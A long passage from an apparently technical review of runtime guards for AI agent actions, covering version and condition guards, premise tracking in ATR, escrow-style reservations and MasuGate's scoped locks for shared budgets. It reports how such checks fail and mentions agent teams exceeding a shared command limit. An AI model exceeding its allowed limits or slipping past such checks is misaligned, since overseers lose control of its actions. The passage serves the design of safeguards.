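Zheng and colleagues replayed the same 3,456 proposals from three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, under each guard. When the guard used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the runtime's number.

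The failure occurs when the model writes the wrong number and the record then changes to match it:

1. The agent reads a snapshot at version 17.
2. In its proposal, the model gives the expected version as 18.
3. The snapshot fails validation, and its version advances to 18.
4. The guard compares 18 with 18, finds a match and promotes the failed snapshot.

If the expected version is one too high, it doesn't match the version of an unchanged record, so the guard blocks a safe promotion. If the record has changed once, the versions match and the guard allows a write it should block.

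Phi-4-mini accounted for the entire 4.9%. It gave a number other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B caused none in this set. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, had a rate of 14.8%, which rose to 31.7% when its proposals were collected again on different hardware. Two larger models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, had rates of 0.1% and 1.1%.

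These models are small by the standards of late 2026. The strongest current models probably copy numbers more reliably, so 4.9% is a poor estimate for a system that uses one of them. But the model doesn't need to supply the number, because the runtime already has it, and a guard that uses the runtime's record doesn't depend on how well the model copies.

Model size matters much less for the comparison between the three guards. A guard's result depends only on the proposed action and the current state, so two models that propose the same action in the same state get the same result. The version and condition guards gave nearly identical results for the small and large models.

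### Conditions that are incomplete or wrong

A condition guard protects only the facts in its condition. Zheng and colleagues damaged their contracts on purpose to find out what would get through. The table gives the share of the 1,600 forced invalidating changes that then led to an unsafe write:

| Defect in the condition | Unsafe writes | What the guard missed |
|---|---|---|
| No policy requirement | 20.0% | every withdrawal of permission |
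| Permission read from an outdated cache | 20.0% | every withdrawal of permission |
| No operational precondition | 16.2% | changes to the record's status, in 13 of the 16 operations |
| No test for whether someone has already applied the action | 10.0% | duplicates, in four operations |
| Looks for a marker of the earlier action instead of its effect | 10.0% | duplicates by someone who left no marker |
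| No integrity requirement | 0% | nothing |
| No integrity requirement and no duplicate test | 15.0% | duplicates and half-finished actions |
| Tests a different record of the same kind | 36.2% | status changes and withdrawals of permission |

Running the test inside the write doesn't help if one of the facts it relies on is a stale copy. When the guard read permissions from an outdated cache, it failed exactly as often as when it had no policy requirement.

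The marker defect is easy to introduce in a refund system. Suppose the guard looks for a "refund sent" note from the agent instead of checking the order's refund total. A colleague who refunds the order by hand leaves no such note, so the guard allows a duplicate refund.

Defects can also hide each other. Removing the integrity requirement did no harm, because the duplicate test blocked the same cases. A developer who tested one requirement at a time might conclude that the integrity requirement was redundant and delete it. If someone later weakened the duplicate test, half-finished actions would get through.

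### Dangers that nobody wrote down

Zheng and colleagues then tried five dangers that the contracts didn't mention. The condition guard allowed the unsafe write in every trial of all five:

| Action | Change after the read | Version guard |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a snapshot. | Someone promotes a newer one. | block |
| Grant a role. | The approval expires. | block |
| Replace a leaked password or key. | Someone else starts replacing it. | block |
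| Delete an unused file. | A new job starts to refer to it. | allow |
| Give a job more workers. | The shared quota runs out. | allow |

The main argument for version guards is that they can stop dangers the contract's author never thought of, because they block an action when the state has changed, regardless of why the change matters. A condition guard blocks fewer safe actions because someone has decided in advance which facts matter. If that decision is wrong, the guard allows the unsafe action.

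The version guard failed on the last two dangers because the change was in another table and didn't affect the target record's version. The epoch guard also failed on them because writes to those two tables didn't advance its counter, which was supposed to cover the whole system.

Three out of five probably overstates how well the version guard would work in practice. In the test, an approval expired through a write to the same row that the agent wanted to change. Many real systems instead store an expiry date and compare it with the clock, so an approval can expire without any write, and the version stays the same. Similarly, promoting a newer snapshot may change only that snapshot's own record. Whether a version guard catches an unforeseen danger therefore depends on whether the database happens to record the relevant change in the row that the agent wants to write to.

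### A condition that spans two tables

The deletion of an unused file shows how to repair an incomplete contract, and why adding the missing condition may not be enough. A file is safe to delete only while nothing refers to it, but the references are in a separate table. Zheng and colleagues compared three deletions at PostgreSQL's default isolation level, with 100 trials in each situation:

| What the deletion tests | Unsafe when the reference was already committed | Unsafe when someone was adding it at the time | Median time |
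|---|---|---|---|
| The file's own row | 100% | 100% | 2.10 ms |
| The row, plus a search for references | 0% | 100% | 2.11 ms |
| The same search, after locking the file's row | 0% | 0% | 2.31 ms |

All three deleted the file correctly when nothing referred to it. The times include the commit and come from a different machine, so they aren't comparable with the earlier times.

The second deletion fails although its condition is complete and part of the write:

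1. A program locks the file's row and adds a reference, but hasn't committed yet.
2. The deletion starts. Its snapshot of the database doesn't contain the new reference. It tries to change the file's row and has to wait for the lock.
3. The other program commits and releases the lock.
4. The deletion continues. It still searches for references in the snapshot from step 2, finds none and deletes the file.

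PostgreSQL's documentation warns that an update can see another program's changes to the row it is updating, but not that program's changes to other rows. So the second evaluation of the WHERE clause, which protected the snapshot promotion, doesn't cover that program's changes to the table of references.

The third deletion works because it uses two statements. The first only locks the file's row, waiting if necessary. The second searches for references and deletes the file. It reads from a new snapshot, so the search includes everything committed before the lock became available. The extra statement added about 0.2 milliseconds.

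Like the dummy row that prevents write skew, this lock works only if every program uses it. Before adding a reference, a program must lock the file's row and check that the file still exists. Serializable transactions would also detect the conflict, but only if every program uses them and makes the same check. The experiment covers only one such condition and one way to coordinate, but PostgreSQL's rule about other rows applies to any condition that uses more than one table, so the problem is not limited to files.

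### A permission in another system

Often the missing fact is in a different system. Zheng and colleagues modelled a guard that asks an authorisation service for permission and then makes a conditional write that tests every requirement except the permission. In the forced test, 9.1% of all cases led to unsafe writes, namely all 320 in which someone withdrew the permission after the service had answered. When changes arrived at random, the rate was at most 0.5%, or two writes in 400, for the same reason that the separate check did well.

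In the refund example, a conditional write at the payment provider can guarantee that nobody has already refunded the order, which is the fact most likely to change in the last few seconds. It can't test the agent's refund limit or authority if those are stored in other systems. A shop could copy them into the payment database, but the copies could become outdated, as the guard's cache did.

A shared lock can't fix this when an outside company runs one of the systems. The write request has to include the permission in a form that the target system can check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the target system either validate the permission or use up a single-use grant in the same atomic step as the change.

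## Recording which facts justify an action

A conditional write tests only the facts in its condition. For a simple operation, a developer can list those facts in advance. This is harder when an agent works for hours, reads dozens of records, emails and search results, and then proposes an action that depends on only a few of them.

By the time a manager approves the action, some of those inputs will probably have changed. If an agent has read 50 records, and each has an independent 1% chance of changing before the action, the chance that at least one changes is about 39%. Restarting the agent after every change would waste a lot of work, but ignoring changes would allow unsafe actions, so the guard needs a record of which facts the pending action depends on.

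### From reads to an action

Lyu and colleagues built a prototype called ATR that keeps such a record. It stores four kinds of item:

| Item | What ATR stores | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | which record the agent read, a fingerprint of its value, and its version token | the order and the refund limit of 100 |
| Decision | a conclusion and the conditions it needs | The order qualifies for a refund of 80 GBP. |
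| Intent | the proposed operation | "Refund 80 GBP." |
| Effect | the attempt to carry it out | the request to the payment provider |

Arrows connect each read to the decisions that may have used it, each decision to the intents it supports, and each intent to its effect. A decision can use several reads, and each of those reads can also support other decisions.

The conditions attached to a decision, called premises, must stay true for the action to remain justified. A developer writes each premise as a small test that code can rerun, such as "the amount is at most the current limit", and states which fields it uses and what should happen if it fails. The model's written reasoning may help a later audit, but it can't serve as a premise because code can't rerun it.

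ATR also keeps a reverse index, which works like the index of a book. It lists, for each record or field, the decisions or premises that use it. Suppose a manager changes the refund limit while the refund waits for approval:

1. ATR receives a notification that the limit has changed.
2. It looks up the limit in the reverse index and finds the premise that compares the amount with the limit.
3. It follows the arrows forward and finds that the pending refund depends on this premise.
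4. It reads the current limit and reruns the premise. It leaves the premises about delivery and the defect alone.

Notifications can arrive late or get lost, so ATR doesn't rely on them. Just before the action, it rereads every fact the action requires, compares their version tokens with the recorded ones, and reruns the premises whose facts have changed. It then sends the tokens to the target system as a condition on the write.

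### The refund's five later changes

Each check has one of four outcomes:

- **Keep:** the action can go ahead as proposed.
- **Refresh:** ATR updates a detail that doesn't affect the decision, such as the name on a receipt, and the action can go ahead.
- **Replan:** the action is no longer justified, but the task may still be possible, so the agent has to think again.
- **Block:** ATR doesn't release the action, because a condition about safety, authority, policy or an irreversible effect is false, missing, contradictory or impossible to check.

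If several outcomes apply, ATR uses the most severe. Lyu and colleagues give these outcomes for the 80 GBP refund:

| Change after the agent's decision | Premises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes. | No premise uses the name. | refresh |
| The limit falls from 100 to 90. | 80 is still within the limit. | keep |
| The support desk corrects its record to show that the item isn't defective. | The defect premise is false. | replan |
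| The limit falls from 100 to 50. | 80 is over the limit. | block |
| Another worker refunds the order. | The "not yet refunded" premise is false. | block |

All five changes give a record a new version, which Lyu and colleagues call a version conflict. The last three are also decision conflicts, meaning the change makes a premise false or impossible to check. A version guard would stop the refund in all five cases, including the first two, where it is still justified.

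The developer chooses whether a failed premise leads to replanning or a block. A shop might prefer to send the refund back to the agent when the limit falls to 50, so the agent can ask a manager to approve it. Lyu and colleagues chose to block because the limit concerns the agent's authority.

### What ATR guarantees

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that, under five assumptions, an action cannot commit through ATR while a premise is false. This holds for any premise whose failure calls for a block, provided the target system checks the version token of every fact that premise uses. If the premise is already false when ATR checks it, ATR blocks the action. If it becomes false afterwards, a version token changes and the target refuses the write.

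Each assumption rules out a way for this argument to fail:

| Assumption | Example of a failure it rules out |
|---|---|
| Every fact that could affect the action has a recorded path to it. | Nothing links the limit to the refund, so a cut to 50 triggers no check. |
| Each premise's test is correct. | The test for earlier refunds covers only cards and misses store credit. |
| The version token changes whenever the fact changes. | An approval expires by the clock, but its record keeps the same version. |
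| The token sent to the target comes from the same read as the tested value. | ATR reads "not refunded" at version 11. A colleague refunds the order, and ATR then fetches the token separately and gets 12. The target finds version 12, as expected, and pays again. |
| The target checks the tokens and makes the change in one atomic step. | The server accepts the version condition but ignores it. |

A false defect premise leads only to replanning, so the guarantee doesn't cover it unless the shop's policy marks it as critical. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts whose tokens the target can't check.

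Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this second gap. They let ATR check a refund, changed a separate refund policy to disallow it, and then attempted the write. The target committed all 100 invalid refunds when it checked only the order's version, which the policy change hadn't altered, and refused all 100 when it also checked the policy's version. These were 100 repeats of one scripted sequence, so the result isn't an error rate.

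### How ATR performed

The main experiment covered refunds, repairs to a cloud service, and purchasing, with five possible changes in each scenario. Lyu and colleagues ran the resulting 15 cases 210,000 times in total. ATR produced the intended outcome every time. Without a check, all 126,000 unsafe actions went ahead. A guard that made the agent replan after any version change stopped all of these, but also forced replanning in all 84,000 runs where the action was still safe.

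The 210,000 runs are much weaker evidence than they appear. The software is deterministic, so repeating a case adds almost nothing. The runs involved no language model, and the rules that ATR ran also defined the correct outcomes. The experiment shows that ATR applies its premises correctly, but not that developers write the right premises.

A second experiment tested whether the record survives a long pause. In each of ten cases, the workflow saved its state to disk and closed its database connection. A second program changed the shared data, and the workflow then rebuilt its record and resumed. With its reverse index, ATR reran an average of 0.6 premises per change, compared with 6.0 for a guard that reran all of them. The average is below one because some changes affected no premise. Both guards gave the right outcome in all 100 runs.

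The index saves little time. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR's check took about 0.01 milliseconds and the full check took 2.6 milliseconds. These times exclude network requests, but the index wouldn't save many requests in the final check, where ATR rereads every required fact. For most agents, rerunning every premise would be fast enough.

Rerunning every premise may also be safer, because the reverse index creates a new way to fail. Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the only link between a critical fact and the action, with 35,000 unsafe trials at each rate of removal:

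| Trials missing the link | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% |
| 5% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 9.97% |

Almost every missing link led to a false allow, because nothing else would have triggered ATR to rerun the premise. A guard that reran every premise should still catch these changes, as long as the premise exists. Lyu and colleagues chose the removal rates and have no data on how often links are missing in real systems.

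### Recording everything the agent saw

In He and Yu's design, trusted software stands between the agent and all its sources and records everything it passes on, including database rows, documents, policies, approvals and the agent's own stored memories. This avoids having to work out which inputs mattered. If the agent receives a summary, the record includes the sources behind it. The software then seals the record together with the exact proposed action, so that the agent can't later leave out an inconvenient input.

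The record contains more than the action depends on, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a language model. It doesn't cover what the model learned in training or anything that reaches the agent by another route. If the action depends on either, He and Yu's guarantees don't apply.

Before the commit, the guard applies one of two standards. Trusted rules for each kind of operation determine which standard applies, so the agent can't choose the easier one.

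The strict standard, which He and Yu call Cognitive Serializability, requires a common moment at which every value the agent saw matches the current value and the same policy applies. Those values must then stay protected until the commit. If an agent reads an order at 9:00 and a refund limit at 11:00, the two values may never have been current at the same time before, but the guard confirms that they are now. Meeting the standard therefore proves that the facts the agent reasoned from are all true when the action takes place, but not that the reasoning was sound. The refund would still pass if the agent had misread a photo of the item.

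The weaker standard, Effect-Compatible Cognitive Admission, lets inputs change. A rule written in advance tests the exact action against all the current inputs and the current policy. Passing this test proves that the action is acceptable now, but the test doesn't check the agent's original reasoning. For example, an agent may order from a supplier because it is the cheapest, and a rival may then undercut it. The order may still meet every purchasing rule even though the agent's reason for it no longer holds.

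For the refund, the strict standard would reject all five changes, assuming the agent saw the customer's name. The weaker standard would give the same results as ATR if its rule contained the same five conditions. The strict standard is more useful when an action depends on a judgement that no rule can repeat, such as whether a photo shows a defect.

A guard that applies the weaker standard has to test all the current inputs together. Suppose a buyer has a credit cap of 100 and already owes 20, and the agent proposes an order for 60. If the debt rises to 35, the new total of 95 is still within the cap. If the cap instead falls to 80, the total of 80 is still within it. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the cap of 80, but a guard that tested each change separately, using the old value of the other input, would allow the order.

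Under either standard, each fact must also stay protected from change until the commit. A lock can do this for facts in the guard's own database. For a fact held elsewhere, He and Yu's main method requires its owner to reserve the value for this action until the commit. An approval with a future expiry date isn't enough, because the owner could withdraw it before then. A reservation would have prevented the 100 invalid refunds in Lyu and colleagues' test, but many outside services don't offer reservations.

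### Testing the two standards

He and Yu built a prototype on PostgreSQL and tested it on 28 scenarios, 100 times each. Seven scenarios involved changed inputs, and the others covered problems such as altered records, repeated requests and missing locks. A database using only Serializable transactions accepted every action whose supplier certificate, policy or authority had changed. He and Yu report that their prototype handled all 28 scenarios as specified and never allowed an unjustified action.

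However, the specification for one scenario contains an error. An agent proposes an order for 60 items while the buyer's existing exposure rises to 45 and the cap falls to 80. He and Yu report that the weaker standard allowed the order in every run, and they count this as correct because "60 + 45 ≤ 80". The sum is 105, so the guard should have refused the order. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same numbers as an example of an order that breaks the cap. Either they described the scenario wrongly or the prototype allowed an unsafe order 100 times, so their claim that no unjustified actions occurred is unreliable for the weaker standard.

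The prototype added 3.22 milliseconds to each commit on average and 8.41 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These times cover checking the sealed record, taking locks, verifying signatures and writing a receipt. They don't include requesting a reservation from an outside company, which could take much longer.

He and Yu also measured how many actions each standard allowed as more inputs changed. When changes affected 20% of transactions, the strict standard committed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker one 92.8%. The weaker standard allowed almost two thirds of the actions that the strict one rejected. This share depends on how many of the simulated changes were harmless, so it doesn't predict the results for a real business.

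### Who writes the conditions

Software can log what an agent reads, but someone still has to decide which facts must remain true for an action to be justified. In Lyu and colleagues' work, developers wrote every premise by hand, and He and Yu assume that trusted people have already identified the relevant facts. Zheng and colleagues showed that when such a list was incomplete, their condition guard allowed every danger left out of it.

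Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft LeanGuard's rules from written company policies, then had people review and correct them. This produced 45 rules covering 43 tools, but they don't report how many mistakes the reviewers fixed. With LeanGuard running, a model judge still flagged 5.6% of customer-service sessions for breaking the written policy, compared with 9.7% without it. The judge makes mistakes, but it also checks requirements that nobody had turned into rules.

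*NOMOS* provides the most detailed measurements of errors in model-written rules. In the study, a 26-billion-parameter model extracted rules from the policies of a simulated airline and shop. The model could use only conditions from a human-written list, and it had to match each policy sentence to a condition and to the right tools. Even so, 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop had structural defects. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

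Simple checks against the tool descriptions caught these defects. A stronger model made fewer such mistakes, but one of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

Other rules run as written but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying old sessions in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those sessions.

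Missing rules are harder to find because they never block anything. In the shop, 40 of the 582 changes that the finished guard allowed broke the policy. Of these, 21 broke one of two requirements that the model had never turned into rules. One concerned which card or account may receive a refund, and the other banned exchanging an item for itself.

The reference rules for counting violations also did not properly cover those two requirements. After an audit revealed this and the requirements were added, the measured violation rate with the guard rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the guard had not changed.

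An earlier measurement of model-written rules supports the same conclusion. According to *NOMOS*, *AgentSpec* found that such rules for household-style agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. The rules were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed 29% of what they should have flagged.

### What tool contracts leave out

Some researchers have models infer conditions from a tool's description instead of a company policy. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had models write contracts for 100 artificial tools, listing what each tool needs before it runs and what it produces. With the tools' documentation and records of successful runs, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 for needs and 0.98 for results on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing items. It reproduced 77% of the contracts exactly.

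Babu and Iyer used the contracts to decide which tool to show an agent at each step of a task. With contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation alone, the agent saw the correct next tool in 84.1% of steps. With records of successful runs, it saw the correct tool in every step. Documentation alone was not always enough. For example, the documentation for a calendar search said that it returned a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one particular event. The perfect score may overstate how well the method works, because both the records and the test came from correct runs of the benchmark's tasks.

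The conditions in these contracts are also easier to infer than the ones a guard needs. A model can often tell from a tool's inputs that the agent must have an event identifier. But a refund tool's description may not mention that nobody can have refunded the order already, which is a business rule about a state that other people can change. Babu and Iyer tested the contracts for choosing tools, not for preventing unsafe actions, and they recommend that people review contracts for tools that send, delete or share things.

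*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks one condition before each tool call and another on its result. It checks the first against the agent's own record of verified facts rather than the live system, so it would miss a change made by another worker. On one benchmark, it rejected 29.4% of calls, but only 4.1% of calls were rejected because a required earlier step or state was missing. Many of the other rejections were for invented values, badly formed requests or empty results. Liu and colleagues found that the checks helped agents finish tasks, but they didn't measure how many of the conditions or rejections were correct.

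None of these studies measured how often a model finds all the facts that an action depends on. Until someone does, a cautious designer can treat unexplained changes as reasons to stop. ATR has an option that links every input to the action. If an input changes and has no precise test, ATR makes the agent replan or blocks the action. Forgetting to write a test then causes an unnecessary delay instead of an unsafe action.

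This option doesn't catch every omission. Suppose a manager leaves the refund limit at 100 but adds a note to the same record that it no longer covers clearance items. The existing test only checks the amount against the limit, so a refund for a clearance item still passes. The option also can't catch a change in something the agent never read, such as a new reference to a file the agent is about to delete.

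## Limits shared by several agents

A refund check relies mostly on facts about one order, which few other actions change. A budget, stock level or quota is harder to protect because every action that draws on it changes a fact that all the others rely on.

Peng and Wu give a small example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9.

1. Agent 1 proposes to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account. Its guard reads that the team has spent 9, adds 1, and allows the transfer.
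2. Agent 2 proposes to transfer 1 credit from Bob's account. The first transfer hasn't committed yet, so this guard also reads 9 and allows the transfer.
3. Both transfers commit, and the team has spent 11.

Both guards read the correct total. A version token on each account wouldn't have helped, because the agents changed different accounts, one Alice's and the other Bob's. This is an example of write skew. Both checks relied on the team's total spending, which changes when either account does.

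If several agents share a limit of 10 transfers and the database keeps the total in one row, a conditional write can stop them from exceeding the limit. A single transaction records the transfer and adds 1 to the total, and it commits only if the new total is at most 10. This is harder when the limit covers a moving 24-hour window, because no single row holds the total. It also gets harder as managers add rules, such as a limit per agent or a risk score.

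### What counts as a correct outcome

Peng and Wu propose a standard for such cases, policy-state serializability. The policy state consists of every fact that the rules in force may consult, such as past spending, limits and approvals. A set of overlapping actions meets the standard if they could be put in a one-at-a-time order with four properties:

- Each decision is the one the policy gives in the state just before that action's place in the order.
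- Each allowed action takes effect at its place, and each denied action has no effect.
- The order produces the same effects and the same final policy state as the real run.
- An action that finished before another began also comes before it in the order.

In symbols, the first two properties are:

```
dᵢ   = Pᵢ(rᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ))
Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, rᵢ)    if dᵢ is "allow"
Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ            if dᵢ is "deny"
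```

Sᵢ is the policy state before action i, and rᵢ is the request. Qᵢ looks up the facts that the policy Pᵢ needs, dᵢ is the decision, and Eᵢ is the action's effect on the policy state.

In the example, S₁ is 9 credits spent. The first transfer would bring spending to 10, so d₁ is "allow" and S₂ is 10. The second would bring it to 11, so d₂ is "deny" and spending stays at 10. Swapping the agents gives the same total, so neither order allows both transfers. The real run allowed both, so it fails the standard.

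The standard also rules out false blocks caused by bad state. If a guard refused a lone transfer because an outdated copy showed 10 credits spent, no order of actions would justify the refusal. However, an action waiting for approval doesn't count until someone resolves it, so a system can meet the standard even if every approved action fails its final check.

### What the locks must cover

Peng and Wu built MasuGate, a prototype that runs on PostgreSQL and enforces this standard. The operator of each tool, whom they call the provider, writes a contract listing the facts policies may read and the facts each action reads or changes. The contract assigns these facts to scopes, which are names for pieces of policy state, such as "team-budget:research". Policies are short rules without loops or arbitrary code, so MasuGate can work out in advance which facts a policy may read.

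Peng and Wu prove that every run meets the standard if the contracts are sound and MasuGate protects overlapping scopes until each decision and its effect are final. A contract is sound if, for every action i:

```
Rᵢᴾ ∪ Rᵢᴱ ∪ Wᵢᴱ ⊆ scopesᵢ
```

The declared scopes must cover everything the policy reads (Rᵢᴾ), everything the action's effect reads (Rᵢᴱ), and everything the effect changes (Wᵢᴱ).

The proof places each allowed action at the moment it commits and each denied action at the moment MasuGate records the denial. If another action could change a fact that the policy read, both actions must have declared that fact's scope, so MasuGate makes them take turns, reserves the amount, or checks the fact again. At the moment of commit or recorded denial, the facts are therefore still as the policy read them, so the decision is correct.

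This argument fails if even one scope is missing. Suppose a purchasing tool spends from the team's budget, but its contract lists only the stock level and its policy doesn't read the budget. MasuGate then detects no overlap with a transfer, so a purchase can use the last credit between the transfer's check and its commit. MasuGate rejects a contract that has no function for finding scopes, but it can't detect when that function misses one. Declaring extra scopes is safe and only makes more actions wait.

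The theorem also assumes that the providers' code works as promised and that every change to the policy state goes through MasuGate. An administrator who edits the spending table directly bypasses the scopes unless the provider makes those edits follow the same contract.

### Five ways to protect the last credit

The remedies differ most when an action has to wait for a person. Suppose agent 1's transfer has to wait an hour for a manager's approval. Meanwhile, agent 2 needs the same team's last credit, and agent 3 is working for another team.

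The simplest remedy is one lock for the whole system. Each guard takes the lock, reads the total, decides, commits the action and releases the lock. When no approval is needed, agent 2's guard reads 10 and denies the second transfer, but agent 3 must wait for both. When a manager must approve the action, the system must either keep the lock for an hour, which blocks the other agents, or release it and check again when the manager answers.

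A developer can instead write the budget check into the transfer tool and run the check and the transfer in one serializable transaction. Agent 3 then doesn't have to wait, because its team uses different data. But the rule is now part of the tool's code, so changing a 24-hour limit to a seven-day one means editing code that everyone has to trust. Peng and Wu made five policy changes both in hand-written code and in MasuGate. The hand-written version required changes to 22 lines of trusted code, while MasuGate required changes to 4, plus 18 lines of policy text.

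With scoped locks, MasuGate keeps the policy separate from the tool:

1. It works out which scopes the policy and the action use.
2. It locks only those scopes.
3. It reads the current facts and evaluates the policy.
4. It commits the action if the policy allows it, and then releases the locks.

If the policy requires human approval, MasuGate releases the locks during the wait and repeats the check afterwards, because Agent 2 may have spent the credit in the meantime.

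A hold prevents this by keeping the team's budget scope locked until the manager answers. Agent 3 can continue, but agent 2 has to wait an hour for a decision on the credit.

A reservation sets aside only the 1 credit. Other guards count it as spent, so agent 2's request is refused immediately. If the manager approves, the transfer uses the reserved credit. Otherwise, the credit becomes available again.

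| Remedy during the approval | Agent 3, in another team | Agent 2, in the same team | Agent 1's approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock, kept | waits | waits | goes ahead |
| Global lock, released and rechecked | continues | may take the credit | may fail |
| Transaction or scoped locks, with a recheck | continues | may take the credit | may fail |
| Hold on the team's budget | continues | waits | goes ahead |
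| Reservation of 1 credit | continues | gets a refusal at once | goes ahead |

### Reservations as escrow

Reservations of this kind come from a database method O'Neil described in 1986. *The Escrow Transactional Method* was designed to let a clerk quote a customer a price and delivery date without another order taking the goods in the meantime. Locking the stock record during the conversation would have held up every other clerk, so the method sets aside only the quantity under discussion.

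While orders are open, the database doesn't know what the final stock will be, because any order may go through or fall through. It therefore tracks the lowest and highest values the stock could reach. O'Neil works through an example that starts with 100 items:

| Event | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Order 1 reserves 50. | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 asks for 50 and requires that at least 20 remain. The database refuses, because the lowest value would be 0. | 50 | 100 |
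| Order 2 reserves 20 and requires that at least 30 remain. | 30 | 100 |
| Order 1 asks for 20 more. The database refuses, because the lowest value would be 10, which breaks order 2's condition. | 30 | 100 |
| Someone begins a return of 30 items. | 30 | 130 |
| Order 1 commits. | 30 | 80 |
| The customer cancels order 2. | 50 | 80 |
| The return commits. | 80 | 80 |

The database grants a request only if every condition would hold under any combination of commits and cancellations. Additions and subtractions give the same total in any sequence, so the database only needs to check the lowest and highest possible totals. It also answers each request immediately, so two orders can't wait for each other forever.

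Only the highest possible total matters for the team's budget. With 9 credits spent and 1 reserved, the final total will be 9 or 10. A second request for 1 credit could bring it to 11, so the guard refuses. If the manager then rejects the first transfer, the refusal proves unnecessary, and agent 2 has to ask again. O'Neil expected such cases to be rare in most businesses, with airline bookings as an exception.

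O'Neil's escrow method works for quantities that go up and down. A guard can't set aside one unit of a fact such as "the item is defective" or "the supplier's certificate is valid", so facts like these need a hold or a recheck.

Some systems reject an action that can't fit in the budget but set nothing aside for one that can, so two actions can both pass the check and together exceed the limit. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents under resource limits, distinguishes this preflight check from a reservation. Before an action starts, a reservation records the most it could use, and the system later replaces that maximum with the measured amount.

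The maximum can be far above the real cost of a language model call because nobody knows the length of the answer in advance. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) measured a default method that reserved four to six times the real cost of calls. A call that costs 1 credit could thus tie up 5, and the guard would refuse other calls that the budget could cover. A method that learned from earlier calls reserved a median of about twice the real cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought the median close to the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. With reasoning models, even the maximum may be too low, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the cap on output length doesn't limit.

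Another option is to divide the budget into quotas for each agent in advance. The agents then don't need to coordinate, but one can run out while another still has some of its quota left.

### How MasuGate performed

Peng and Wu first tested the race condition by sending 256 transfers from many clients against a budget with room for 50. They compared MasuGate with a plain check followed by a write, and with Cedar, for which the application looked up the total and passed it with the request.

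| Method | Transfers committed, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Plain check, then write | 79.4 |
| Cedar, with the total supplied in the request | 80.8 |
| Global lock | 50 |
| Hand-written transaction | 50 |
| MasuGate, with scoped locks or reservations | 50 |

Cedar evaluated its rule correctly each time, but the extra transfers went through because the totals it used had gone out of date before the writes. Any policy engine connected in this way would have the same problem. The size of the overspend depends on how many transfers are in progress at once, so the figure of about 80 isn't a typical error rate.

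The next test measured throughput for 512 valid transfers spread over 16 scopes. When the protected step had no extra work, MasuGate with scoped locks completed 88.9 transfers a second, about 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds inside the protected step, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second and the global lock 52.7. The hand-written transaction was slightly faster than MasuGate in that setting, so keeping the policy separate from the tool reduced throughput by about 7%.

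Approvals proved more expensive to protect. In one test, 64 clients made transfers for up to 64 teams, and a tenth of the transfers waited one second for approval. Other transfers competed for the same budgets. The table shows how many approvals had lost their justification by the time they arrived, and how many unrelated transfers finished during that second:

| Method | Approvals lost | Unrelated transfers finished, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
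|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock, kept | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock, released and rechecked | 100% | 100% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| MasuGate, scoped locks and a recheck | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, holds | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reservations | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

The two methods that recheck the budget lost every approval because the test let a competing transfer take the budget first. The recheck still stopped the approved transfer from overspending, but the manager's time was wasted. Holds and reservations kept every approval.

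The protection from holds and reservations slowed other work once many teams were active. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queues in the prototype and extra work in the database. Methods that only recheck also slowed sharply at 64 teams, so holds and reservations explain only part of the slowdown. A better implementation might reduce it, but they didn't test one.

Their last experiment simulated purchasing. In each run, 256 scripted purchases had to respect a daily cost limit for each user, a budget for each team, the stock of each item and, in some cases, an approval. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with two products for controlling agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. The figures are averages over five runs:

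| System | Purchases completed | Of these, valid | Limits exceeded, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 1 team budget, 1 item's stock |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 8 users' daily costs, 8 team budgets, 1 item's stock |
| MasuGate, scoped locks | 70.6 | 70.6 | none |
| MasuGate, reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | none |

The Microsoft toolkit enforced limits only when the check and the charge happened together. Its built-in cost guard checks and charges a user's daily cost in one atomic step, and no user exceeded that limit in any run. Its checks on team budgets and stock ran before the database write, with no protection between the two, and one team and one item went over their limits in every run.

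Peng and Wu chose how to connect both products to the database, and a company that tied the products' decisions to its transactions might get better results. The experiment also used scripts with fixed delays instead of a language model, on a single PostgreSQL server, so it can't show how often real agents collide. MasuGate doesn't yet have a method for handling effects outside the database, such as a payment through another company.

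### Shared limits with real models

Two studies tested shared limits with language models. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a task and a joint limit of 20 command runs. One agent planned, one ran commands and one checked the result.

| What the team had | Teams that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| The limit only | 5 of 5 |
| The limit and a live count | 4 of 5 |
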